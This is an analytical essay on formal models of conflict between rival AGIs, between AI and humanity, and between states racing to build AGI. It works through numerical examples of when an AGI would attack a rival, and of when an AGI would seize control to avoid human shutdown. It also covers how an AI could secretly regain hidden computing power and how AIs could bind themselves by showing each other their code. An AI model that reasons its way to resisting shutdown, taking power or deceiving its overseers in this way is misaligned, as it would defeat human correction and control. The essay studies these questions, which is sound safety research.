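The disagreement narrows when the laggard has almost no chance of defending itself in time. Suppose that victory is worth 100 to the laggard, survival beside a rival 20 and destruction 0. It thinks the leader is 90 per cent likely to attack, and that its own attack would have a 10 per cent chance of success against a leader that is not attacking. Attacking is then worth 2.8. If the laggard has an 8 per cent chance of finishing a defence before the leader's attack arrives, defending is worth about 3.4, so it should defend. If that chance is only 1 per cent, defending is worth about 2.2, so it should attack, and it becomes titotal's desperate AI.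 Even then, its attack will usually come too late, because the leader will probably attack, and the leader's attack would arrive first.

### Not knowing who is ahead

An AGI may not know whether it is the leader, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let the lag be negative. An AGI that knows the gap is six months but has no idea who is ahead gives equal probability to lags of plus and minus six months. They argue that this uncertainty discourages attack, because the AGI's own attack is less likely to succeed and its rival is more likely to attack first, which makes a defence more valuable.

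How much an AGI's doubt about whether it leads matters depends on how good peace is and whether a late defence can work. Suppose the rival will attack, a leader's defence is always ready in time, and a laggard's is ready half the time. Victory is worth 100, survival 80 and destruction 0. An AGI that is sure it leads gets 100 by attacking and 80 by defending, so it attacks. An AGI that thinks it has an even chance of leading gets 50 on average by attacking, since it wins if it is ahead and is destroyed if it is behind. It gets 60 on average by defending, so it defends.

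If survival is worth only 20, however, defending yields 15 and attacking still yields 50. Attacking is also better if survival is worth 80 but a laggard's defence is never ready in time, because attacking then yields 50 and defending yields 40. If the rival is defending, the AGI risks nothing worse than a failed attack. Not knowing whether it is ahead or behind therefore restrains an AGI that values coexistence and has a real chance of protecting itself, but not an unbounded maximiser.

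### More than two rivals

Adding rivals makes complete victory harder. If an AGI had a 92 per cent chance against each rival, and those chances were independent, its chance of beating them all would be 66 per cent with five rivals and 43 per cent with ten. It would also have to divide its resources between the attacks, so each would take longer. Every extra rival is also another possible attacker. Since Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that one finished defence stops attacks from everyone, building a defence becomes more worthwhile as the number of rivals grows.

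Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count an attack as a failure unless it removes every rival. That definition fits an AGI that wants to rule alone, but a slower-growing AGI may be content to remove the one rival that is outgrowing it. Additional rivals make that attack only slightly harder, though they may punish the attacker or exploit its losses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that such partial victories could be rewarding but do not model them.

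The result also depends on players being able to choose defence. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models play a game in which each player could only attack or do nothing. Players did best by attacking those who did nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another player attacked. The share of games that ended in an attack rose from 65 per cent with two players to 81.3 per cent with three. The models' recorded reasoning also shifted towards vulnerability and preemption, as we would expect if more rivals mean more danger and attacking first is the only protection.

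Part of the rise comes simply from adding a player, because one attack was enough to end a game. If two players attack independently and 65 per cent of their games end in an attack, each attacks about 41 per cent of the time. Three players attacking at the same rate would produce an attack in 79 per cent of games. The players' choices were probably not independent, since copies of one model tend to make similar choices, so this calculation may overstate the effect of adding a player. Even so, the experiment is only weak evidence that a third rival makes each player more likely to attack.

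### When one side works faster

The versions described so far contain head starts but no differences in speed, so the laggard can never become the faster one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that other versions could give each AGI its own times, for example because aligned systems might face an "alignment tax" of extra constraints that make them slightly less capable than unaligned ones.

Separate attack and defence times can reverse the result. Suppose both systems take equally long to take off, but the laggard starts 10 days later. After takeoff, the leader needs 30 days to attack or 20 to defend, while the laggard needs only 5 to attack. If day 0 is the end of the leader's takeoff, the laggard attacks on day 15. The leader's defence would not be ready until day 20, or its attack until day 30, so it loses whichever it chooses. If the leader needed only 14 days to attack, it could win,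 but only by starting at once. It would then be in the position of the slower leader in the table of four positions, which should strike before its faster rival is ready.

Takeoff time no longer cancels out either. If the laggard in this example took 6 days longer to take off, its attack would arrive on day 21, a day after the leader had finished its defence.

A faster leader, by contrast, has a reason to wait, because under the ratio form its chance of winning keeps rising. But the laggard can use the delay to finish its defence. If the leader can attack from day 30 and the laggard's defence will be ready on day 35, the leader has five days in which to attack. After that, no amount of growth will help it, because the model treats a finished defence as unbreakable.

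If defences are less absolute, the leader has to weigh its own growth against its rival's preparations. Suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success now and would have a 70 per cent chance in a month, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the laggard will complete a defence by then. Waiting gives an overall chance of 56 per cent, so the leader should attack now. If the chance of a completed defence were only 10 per cent, waiting would give 63 per cent, so the leader should wait. A leader that is pulling away may therefore also attack early, though for a different reason from a leader that is losing ground.

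Giving each AGI its own fixed AT and DT is still a crude way to represent growth. A fast-growing AGI might need 40 days for an attack begun today but only 10 for one begun next month. A full model of unequal growth would let AT and DT change while the AGIs were preparing, which *The Polarity Problem* doesn't attempt.

### Four other assumptions

Once the times are fixed, the model's outcome is certain. An attack succeeds completely if it arrives even an hour before the defence is ready, and otherwise achieves nothing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing this rule with a contest success function, in which each side's strength depends on the time since its takeoff began. The course of the takeoff would then affect the result, as it does in Bostrom's example.

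The AGIs also meet only once. This is reasonable if the first attack settles everything, but a leader whose attack fails will probably try again, and new software brings new flaws. If an attack had a 10 per cent chance of getting through each year, a defender would have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years. The laggard defends mainly because a finished defence is safe, so the assumption of a single meeting accounts for much of the difference from titotal.

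The AGIs in the model do not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that neither AGI could trust the other to keep a deal. They grant that gains from trade might give a leader reason to keep one, which would favour a multipolar outcome.

Finally, neither AGI knows what the other has chosen. If the laggard could see the leader preparing an attack, it would certainly defend, and leaders should be more cautious if they can't hope to catch the laggard unprepared. But if the laggard could see the leader working on something else, it would no longer fear that the leader would strike first, which was its main reason not to attack. Openness could make either side safer or more exposed, depending on which of them was hostile.

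### Ways to make a successful attack less likely

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer if several AGIs survived, so they look for ways to protect the laggard. Three of their proposals change the times directly. Engineers could reduce DT by finding and patching flaws in advance. More AGI projects would reduce LT by filling the gaps between competitors. Restricting the resources available to AGIs would lengthen AT and DT but leave LT unchanged. In their example, AT is 100 days, DT is 50 and LT is 51, so the leader wins by one day. If scarcity makes attack and defence each take 50 per cent longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 126, so the laggard survives.

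That example works because an attack takes longer than a defence. If AT is 50 and DT is 100, the leader wins with or without the restriction. The restriction also makes a laggard's attack on a defending leader more dangerous, because the attack arrives on day 126 and the leader's defence is not ready until day 150. Without the restriction, the attack would arrive on day 101, a day after the defence was ready. Shorter lags don't protect the laggard in this case either. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defence probably takes longer than attack, and if so, two of these three proposals would often fail.

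A head start on defence could still work, but only if the laggard receives it. Project Glasswing gave early access mainly to American firms, and Mosk points out that this made software security unequal between countries. In a rivalry between AGIs, if only the leader received this help, its attack on the laggard would be as dangerous as before.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it is more feasible to influence what AGIs believe and want. Developers could limit what each AGI learns about its rivals' capabilities and its own place in the race. Political scientists usually expect better information to prevent wars by helping the two sides reach a bargain, but this model rules out bargains. A slower-growing AGI also cannot fear being left behind if it doesn't know it is growing more slowly. Another option is to build AGIs that care much less about the distant future, or whose satisfaction has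 an upper limit, so that sole control is worth little more to them than sharing power.

They also propose making attackers lose more if they fail, for instance by losing trade. Trade is more likely among AGIs with different strengths. Differences would also stop one method of attack from working on all of them, but people might then be unable to align them all with one method. Having more AGI projects would also make it harder for people to detect and disable dangerous systems, or to agree not to build them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are therefore unsure that more projects or more variety would make people safer overall. They are more confident in the proposals based on uncertainty and on greater losses from a failed attack.

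Those two measures would work best together. An attacker that is 92 per cent sure of winning will hold back only if its loss from failure would be at least 11.5 times its gain from victory, both measured against not attacking. If it is only 60 per cent sure, a loss of 1.5 times the gain is enough.

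## Why rivals may fail to agree on peace when power is shifting

The models so far treat the value of peace as fixed, but rivals can negotiate over it. War destroys things that both sides want, so some division of those things should leave each side better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon asked why leaders who understand this still go to war. One of his answers, the commitment problem, applies directly to rivals that grow at different rates.

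### The bargain that should prevent war

Suppose that A and B are disputing a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins it with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of its value. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Both do better from a peaceful division if A's share lies between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If rivals A and B each have a 50 per cent chance of victory and war destroys 20 per cent of the prize, war is worth 0.4 to each, so both do better with a peaceful split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range is always d, the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein misstates the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), where p is A's chance of victory. That is B's payoff from war, which is also 0.4 here, so the range would have no width.

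Even when one side is much stronger, there is a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If A would win 80 per cent of the time and war would destroy 10 per cent of the prize, A needs at least 0.72 of the prize to accept peace. Its weaker rival can concede that share and keep 0.28, which is more than the 0.18 it could expect from war.

Bargaining can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of victory and B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, A wants at least 56 per cent of the prize and B wants at least 48 per cent, which together exceed the whole. Fearon points out that they cannot resolve the disagreement just by telling each other what they know, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength, and revealing a plan to win makes it less likely to work.

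Two sides may both prefer a deal to war but fail to reach one because one of them would later break it. This commitment problem can arise even when both sides know everything about each other. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that disputes over an indivisible prize are in fact commitment problems. For example, two AIs that each want sole control of the world could toss a coin for it. If each had an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the prize's value, the toss would be worth 0.5 of the prize to each and the war only 0.4. But the loser of the toss would have no reason to hand over control.

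### How a shift in power breaks the bargain

Suppose the benefits arrive in two equal periods, each worth 1. The declining side, whose relative power is falling, has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today, and war would destroy 10 per cent of the benefits still to come. In the second period, the rising side will concede only what the declining side could get by fighting then. If the declining side's chance of winning is then q, the concession is worth 0.9q.

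Fighting now brings the declining side 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44. The best peaceful offer gives it the whole of the first period and 0.9q in the second, so it attacks if

1.44 > 1 + 0.9q

This is true when q is below about 49 per cent. Both sides would prefer war to be replaced by a deal that gave the declining side three-quarters of the benefits in each period. The declining side would get 1.5 instead of 1.44, and the rising side would get 0.5 instead of 0.36. But the rising side could do better by breaking the deal in the second period, and the declining side knows this in advance.

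A longer future makes the problem worse. Suppose the benefits continue forever and the discount factor is 0.9, meaning that each period's benefits count for 90 per cent as much as those of the period before. The total is then worth 10, and fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. Peace is worth at most 1 + 8.1q, where q is the declining side's later chance of winning. That side therefore attacks if q will be below 76.5 per cent, which is less than four percentage points below its current 80 per cent.

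The threshold rises because the side gaining power can hand over no more than the current period's benefits, which are a small share of the benefits over a long future. If two AIs are competing for control of the long-term future, hardly anything they have today is valuable enough to make up for losing it, so the faster-growing one would have to offer mostly promises.

Powell gives a general condition for bargaining to fail. Let T be the total value of the benefits, D what the declining side could secure by fighting now, and R₁ and R₂ what the rising side could secure by fighting now and in the next period. With a discount factor of δ, peace cannot last if

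δR₂ − R₁ > T − (R₁ + D)

The left-hand side measures the shift in power. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, the total value the two rivals save by not fighting. In the example with no end date, T is 10, D is 7.2 and R₁ is 1.8, so the surplus is 1. R₂ is 9(1 − q), and the condition holds when q is below about 65 per cent.

This threshold is lower than 76.5 per cent because the earlier calculation assumes that the rising side will keep everything the two sides save by avoiding a later war. Powell's condition allows for the declining side keeping those savings, so when it is met, peace fails whatever the rules of bargaining. Between the two thresholds, whether peace fails depends on which side has more bargaining power in later talks.

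The table shows how far the declining side's chance of winning must fall, from 80 per cent, before it attacks.

| | Rising side keeps the later saving | Declining side keeps the later saving |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal periods, war destroys 10% | 49% | 38% |
| No end date, discount factor 0.9, war destroys 10% | 76.5% | 65% |
| No end date, discount factor 0.99, war destroys 10% | 79.7% | 69% |
| No end date, discount factor 0.9, war destroys 1% | 78% | 77% |

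Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept in a later peace, not necessarily because it fears a later attack. A slower-growing AI could therefore have a reason to strike even if it were sure that its rival would never destroy it. Fearon adds that the declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting later instead of accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to fight now.

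A first-strike advantage can break a bargain in the same way. Powell explains that a side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of what the rivals are dividing. Between patient rivals, no division is stable if striking first rather than being struck first raises a side's chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d). When war destroys 10 per cent, that threshold is about 11 percentage points.

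Repeated dealings often make cooperation easier because each side can punish a betrayal later, but they do not help when the betrayal destroys its victim. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish the betrayal, and neither can an AI that its rival has deleted.

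### How fast the shift has to be

Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power cause war. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he concedes that the shift required by his condition for war looks very large. He also notes that each side partly chooses its own power, so a declining side can offset some of the loss by spending more on arms. A slower-growing AI could similarly move computing power from its other projects into research or defence.

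But Powell's condition compares one period with the next, and the modeller chooses how long a period is. A fall of 12 points in a year becomes a fall of one point a month if the sides renegotiate monthly. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analysed shifts that continue over any number of periods and found that war follows under broader conditions than Powell's. Slow shifts can cause war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay.

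In the opening example, the slower-growing A starts ahead of B, but its chance of winning falls from 67 to 58 per cent in the first year. If war destroys 10 per cent and the discount factor is 0.9, Powell's condition requires a fall to about 51 per cent, so it does not hold in that year or any later one.

After four years, however, B will have a 69 per cent chance of winning, and A cannot expect B to accept less than it could then get by fighting. Even if B gave A everything until then and the most it could credibly promise afterwards, peace would be worth only 5.92 to A, compared with 6 for attacking today. The difference is small enough that A would no longer have to attack if war destroyed 12 per cent.

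More patient rivals can fight over a much slower shift. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the declining side starts with an 80 per cent chance of winning, that chance must fall by more than 11 percentage points in one year to meet Powell's condition. If the decline continues for seven years, two points a year is enough.

A delayed attack is easy to explain when both sides can see a sudden shift in power coming. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning a war will stay at 80 per cent for nine years and then drop to 50 per cent. A war in the first year would destroy benefits that the two sides could have shared in the meantime, so the declining side waits and attacks just before the drop. An AI that knew when its rival's new data centre would open might likewise wait until just before the opening to attack.

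Whether the faster grower can offer its rival enough to keep the peace can also depend on which of them starts ahead. In the opening example, the slower grower leads and has so much to lose that its rival would have to give it 131 per cent of the first year's benefits, which is impossible. If the growth rates are swapped, the slower grower starts behind, and its rival can satisfy it with 93 per cent of the first year's benefits and smaller shares later.

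Goldstein suggests that rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through continuous shifts in power, and that sudden jumps are more dangerous. He cites Fearon (1996), *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, but that paper uses "continuous" in a different sense, unrelated to speed. In its model, two states bargain over territory, and the territory each holds today determines its chance of winning a war tomorrow. The relation is continuous if a slightly larger concession always changes the odds only slightly. One state can then always find a demand that the other just prefers to accept, so they never fight. Power in this model shifts only when a state makes a concession, whereas an AI can gain power through research its rival never agreed to.

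In Fearon's 1996 model, peace can leave the smaller state with little or nothing. If territory strongly affects the odds of winning, the larger state takes one slice after another, each too small to be worth a war. If the effect is weaker, the two states settle into a rough balance. A weak AI that kept conceding computing power to a strong one might likewise cease to exist without ever reaching a point where fighting was worthwhile.

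### Bargaining over growth itself

Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state may want to limit or give away the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, modeled this idea. He began with two periods and a prize to divide. If neither side discounts the future, war follows when the rising side's chance of winning will more than double. He then let the sides also divide a stock of military resources, and this division determines the odds in a later war.

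War never occurs in the second version, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. The rising side gives up enough resources now to make its promises about the future believable. Chadefaux concludes that shifting power alone cannot explain war, and that something must also make negotiating over power impossible or not worthwhile. States have negotiated over power before, for instance by agreeing to limit their navies.

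An AI could hand over chips, but it could not convince its rival that it had forgotten a better training method. Chadefaux thinks this kind of problem is less serious than it looks, because knowledge wins wars only in combination with material resources, and a side can give up more of those instead. An AI whose methods became twice as efficient every year could keep its power constant by halving its computing power every year. After five years it would be running on about 3 per cent of its original hardware. If it then secretly got the rest back, it would become about 32 times as powerful, so its rival would have to watch it more closely each year.

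Some capabilities also arrive in a single step, as a first nuclear weapon does. The rising side may then have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the rising side becomes the vulnerable one.

The rising side may also want growth for its own sake. Chadefaux remarks that China might not be willing to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. He finds that when the same resources provide both benefits and power, war can occur if the declining side cares more about the future than the rising side does. The declining side wants a large concession now to protect its later position, and an impatient rising side will not grant it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggested building AGIs that care much less about the distant future. On Chadefaux's analysis, that could backfire if developers did it only to the faster-growing AGI.

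### AI and humanity

Goldstein considers a contest between humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power, in which humanity is the declining side. He expects the AIs' power to rise because models improve predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes a related argument about states racing to build superintelligence.

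Goldstein thinks the speed of a power shift matters partly because a rapid one gives the declining side less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation, a point he takes from the political scientist Jack Levy. However, it is hard to tell from the growth of AI abilities how fast military power would shift. Goldstein observes that there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct test answers into a chance of victory.

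People and AIs might also have to bargain over things that change the balance of power. AIs may want the right to improve themselves, and people may want a reliable off-switch. Even a limited right to self-improvement gives the AIs more power, and an AI that accepts an off-switch is weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement. Fearon's 1996 result is a little more encouraging, since small steps can work if each one only slightly changes the odds of winning a conflict. The result is less useful for an off-switch, which is hard to concede in small steps because it either works or does not.

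Goldstein adds that the two sides might be unable to limit a war. States hold back partly because each has cities and civilians that the other could attack in return. AIs might have neither, and their data centres might stand inside human cities. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

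To deal with the shift in power, Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities, limiting how fast they grow, and restricting the use of AIs to improve other AIs. A cap could allow peace where a speed limit would not. Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today, war would destroy 10 per cent of what is at stake, and the discount factor is 0.99. If a speed limit let humanity's chance fall by two percentage points a year for seven years, peace would still be impossible. A cap that held its chance at 75 per cent would leave room for a deal, unless the AIs could bargain humanity down to the least it would accept. In that case, the cap would have to keep humanity's chance just below 80 per cent.

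A cap also has to be believable. If people expect a later government or company to lift it, they still have a reason to act early. People can impose a cap while they control how developers train AIs, but once they lose that control, the AIs would have to agree to it.

Goldstein also proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, so that the two sides agree about the odds of winning a conflict, and property and contract rights that would let AIs trade with people. He further suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, or a role in democratic government. Trade makes peace more valuable, but it does not stop the stronger side from demanding better terms later.

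### When both sides are AIs

Two AIs of similar design would have more in common than an AI and humanity. Both would have backups and data centres, so a rule against attacking backups would protect each. They might also analyse evidence in similar ways and come closer to agreeing about who would win. Human bystanders would gain little from this common ground, because neither AI would have civilians of its own to protect.

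Attacks between AIs might be much less destructive than wars between states, which would make agreement harder. A cyberattack could delete a rival and leave its hardware running for the winner to use. As the last row of the table shows, if war destroys only 1 per cent of the prize, a fall from 80 to below 77 per cent is enough to rule out peace under any bargaining rules. Retaliation or damage to shared infrastructure would increase the losses from fighting and leave more room for a deal.

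The cost of defence can also lead to war, even if power is not shifting. Powell points out that a state may attack because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose that two equally strong AIs each hold half of a prize worth 1, and that war would destroy 10 per cent of it, so each can expect 0.45 from fighting. If peace forces each AI to spend more than a tenth of its half on defence, and the winner of a war could stop spending, both would gain more by fighting.

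Neither AI has authority over the other, so limiting the faster-growing one requires its consent or an outside enforcer. Titotal doubted that anyone except another hostile AI would be strong enough to punish an AI that cheated. That may be true late in the contest, but people could enforce an agreement as long as they controlled the chips and electricity both AIs depended on.

### Reading each other's code

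AIs might also be able to bind themselves by revealing their code to each other, whereas a government cannot show a rival what it will want in ten years. In the simplest scheme, each program compares the other's code with its own, keeps the peace if they match and attacks otherwise. Neither can gain by switching to a more aggressive program, because the other would see the change. For this to work when power is shifting, the code would have to show that the faster-growing AI will still honour the agreed division once it is strong enough to refuse.

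Commenters on titotal's post raised a more thorough solution, the "values handshake", in which two AIs build a joint successor that pursues both their goals in agreed proportions and then hand over all their resources to it, so no rising side remains to break the deal. Suppose the slower grower would win a war today with 80 per cent probability, and war would destroy 10 per cent of the resources. The slower grower should then accept any deal that devotes more than 72 per cent of the resources to its goal, and the faster grower should accept anything above 18 per cent if the alternative is immediate war. The proportions depend on each side's power at the time of the merger, so the faster grower has a reason to stall and the slower grower has a reason to set a deadline.

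For such deals to work, each AI must know that the code it reads is the code its rival is running, and that the rival has no other copies of itself. A merger is worth little to an AI whose partner has kept a backup of its old self and some hidden chips. Each must also be able to work out from the code what the other will do in future situations, especially those where it would gain by cheating.

A mathematical proof might settle that question for a short program that people wrote. But the behaviour of a large neural network depends on billions of numbers produced by training, and Goldstein lists this opacity among the reasons why AIs are hard to predict. Recent research has not found a way to prove that such a model will keep an agreement in every situation. Researchers can test a model and study its internal activity, which gives them evidence about its behaviour but no guarantee.

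Continued growth makes verification harder still. An AI's next upgrade may change its code, so its promise must carry over to every successor. The slower-growing AI, which most needs the assurance, would have to check systems increasingly more capable than itself.

Inspection also endangers the AI being inspected, because its rival may find flaws to attack or methods to copy. A device could run the inspection and report only the result, but both AIs would have to trust whoever built it.

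Even imperfect verification could be enough if war were sufficiently destructive. Suppose the slower grower has an 80 per cent chance of winning today and would get nothing if the deal were broken. If war would destroy 10 per cent of the prize, fighting is worth 0.72 of the prize and a deal in the middle of the bargaining range is worth 0.77, so the slower grower can tolerate only about a 6 per cent risk of being cheated. If war would destroy half of the prize, fighting is worth 0.4 and a deal in the middle of the range is worth 0.65, so it can tolerate a risk of about 38 per cent.

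A less ambitious agreement could cover hardware alone, since chips and electricity are easier to measure than intentions. The AIs could exchange or shut down hardware in small steps so that neither risked much at once. This would be Chadefaux's solution, and neither AI would need to understand the other's code. The agreement would fail if the faster-growing AI could hide a data centre, or if its methods improved so quickly that no acceptable cut in hardware could offset the improvement.

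## Models of states and companies that could strike a rival's AI programme

Most of the recent formal work is about states and companies, which own the hardware AIs run on and can already race, slow down or attack. Economists have modelled races to develop new technologies since about 1980. Models with several rival AIs are harder to build, and nobody can yet test a hardware agreement between two AIs, because no AIs own their hardware. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* covers one AGI and the people who oversee it, and leaves the case of several AGIs to later research.

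Some of these models use "preempt" in the economic sense, in which a company preempts its rival by investing or launching a product first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies two states that race to deploy AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would rather pause. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when companies would slow down without government intervention.

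| Model | Players | What preempting means | How unequal speed enters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | Two identical states | Deploying AGI first | Only in a discussion of monitoring | The size of a shared catastrophe does not deter deployment |
| *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* | One AGI and a human authority | People shut the AGI down | Not at all | Peace is unstable unless the AGI would lose by confronting people |
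| Roussel and colleagues | A leading and a lagging state | Both states race | As a constant gap in capability | Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two companies | No attacks, only faster development | Each company chooses its speed, up to the same maximum | A slowdown can last if the risk of disaster is high enough |

None of these models combines a lasting difference in growth rates with the power to eliminate a rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the research institute RAND, does include sabotage. In its model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike all make the rivalry less stable. Risks that threaten both countries, such as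 misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

### Launching before a rival does

In Tan's model, deploying AGI costs I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a benefit V, of which the second mover gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. The expected payoffs are

First mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D

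The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V is above I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose that deployment lowers a state's payoff by 10, the system has an even chance of being safe, a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 100, and the second mover gains nothing. A state would rather go first than second if V is above 20, but it can expect to gain from deployment only if V is above 120. Between 20 and 120, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both states rush to deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off. If a catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 200 instead, the upper limit rises to 220 and the lower one stays at 20, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

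Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike keeps what it has, because its ability to retaliate deters the enemy. Here π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. With the original numbers, a strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 120. If π is only 10 per cent, victory must be worth more than 1,000. A more destructive war raises both thresholds, so the fear of war does restrain the attacker.

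The two cases differ because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy AGI at the same risk. If the rival would wait too, waiting would avoid the catastrophe, and what a state loses by waiting would matter again. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found stable cooperation possible in a model where states choose before the race begins. Tan's result applies to a race already under way, in which neither state expects the other to stop.

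AIs could face either situation. If two hostile AIs were preparing to overthrow humanity, a failed attempt by one might lead people to shut down both. Since waiting would not protect either AI, the threat of a harsh crackdown would not deter them. An AI that attacks another AI mainly risks its own survival, which is closer to the nuclear case.

A state is more eager to deploy AGI first when it is confident in its own safety work. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, letting the rival go first adds 10 to the state's expected loss. This equals the cost of deployment, so the state would rather go first than second however little AGI is worth.

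Unequal speed matters when states can monitor each other. If a state learns that its rival is years away from deployment, it can spend more time on safety. But a slower state that learns its rival is almost ready may launch an unsafe system immediately to avoid losing everything. Its position is as desperate as that of titotal's slow-growing AI, but it launches its own system instead of attacking its rival.

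Tan proposes a treaty that guarantees the second mover part of the prize. In the example, a share of about 45 per cent would raise the lower limit from 20 to 220, the point at which deployment benefits the two states jointly. However, a completely dominant winner could ignore the treaty, so the commitment problem remains.

### When fear of catastrophe leads to restraint

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result because pausing can reduce the risk in their model. A state can either race and accept a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause and make its system fully safe but develop it more slowly. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe.

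In a simplified version, two equally capable states compete for a prize that only one can have, and the risk depends on how the winner developed its system. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races alone, it is sure to win and gets 0.85 − 0.15C, which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 2.3. If C is higher, neither wants to be the first to break a joint pause. But if one expects the other to race, it should race too, because pausing loses the prize without reducing the risk.

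Roussel and colleagues call this case "Trust", because both states prefer a joint pause but neither wants to pause alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions used to justify the race imply that racing could cause a great-power war or a loss of control over AI. If C is too low for a joint pause to last, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Preemption" and find it most often when the states are nearly equal.

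When one state is ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause, and an 80 per cent chance if only the laggard races. If the laggard races, the leader gets 0.8 − 0.03C by pausing and about 0.81 − 0.15C by racing, so it should pause unless C is very small. If the leader pauses, the laggard gets 0.17 − 0.03C by racing and 0.05 by pausing, so it should race if C is below 4. If C is above 4, both states pause.

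The gap between the states never changes in this model. If the leader were growing faster, the laggard's 20 per cent chance would shrink while it paused, giving it a reason to race early. The laggard also cannot attack the leader, so the model covers only its choice between developing carefully and cutting corners.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more capable company gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Suppose that racing would increase both companies' profits by 10 per cent a year, while keeping pace with safety research would limit them to 60 per cent of full speed and increase profits by 6 per cent a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, both companies do better by slowing down together when that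 risk is above 4 per cent a year.

A lasting joint slowdown is not an equilibrium when risk is low, and permanent racing is not one when risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be an equilibrium, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Under the slowdown strategy, a company that has fallen behind develops at full speed, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety level and waits for its rival or for safety research to catch up. A slower company has little to fear from being behind, because the leader's own interest in avoiding disaster leads it to wait.

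Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. If one company secretly develops at full speed while its rival keeps to 60 per cent, it gains a lead of 2.4 months of full-speed development after six months and 4.8 months after a year. A longer delay between internal use and release lets it build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the slowdown more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress transparency about internal models. If attacks were possible, a slower company could also learn from this transparency that it was about to lose its last chance to strike.

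### An AGI and the people who can shut it down

The January 2026 paper *Formal Analysis* models an AGI that earns one unit of reward in each period while it runs and values each period at 99 per cent of the one before. If people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down in each period, cooperation is worth about 50 units. Seizing control removes the risk of shutdown, so it is worth 99 units minus whatever the AGI loses in the confrontation. The AGI therefore seizes control if it would lose less than about 49 units. If people expect that, they have a reason to shut it down first.

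Without any risk of shutdown, cooperation would be worth 100 units, and the AGI would have no reason to confront anyone. If the risk rose to 10 per cent per period, it would be willing to lose almost 90 units to seize control. So if people distrust an AGI and become more willing to shut it down, they can strengthen its motive to resist. The paper mentions this effect but leaves it out of the formal game.

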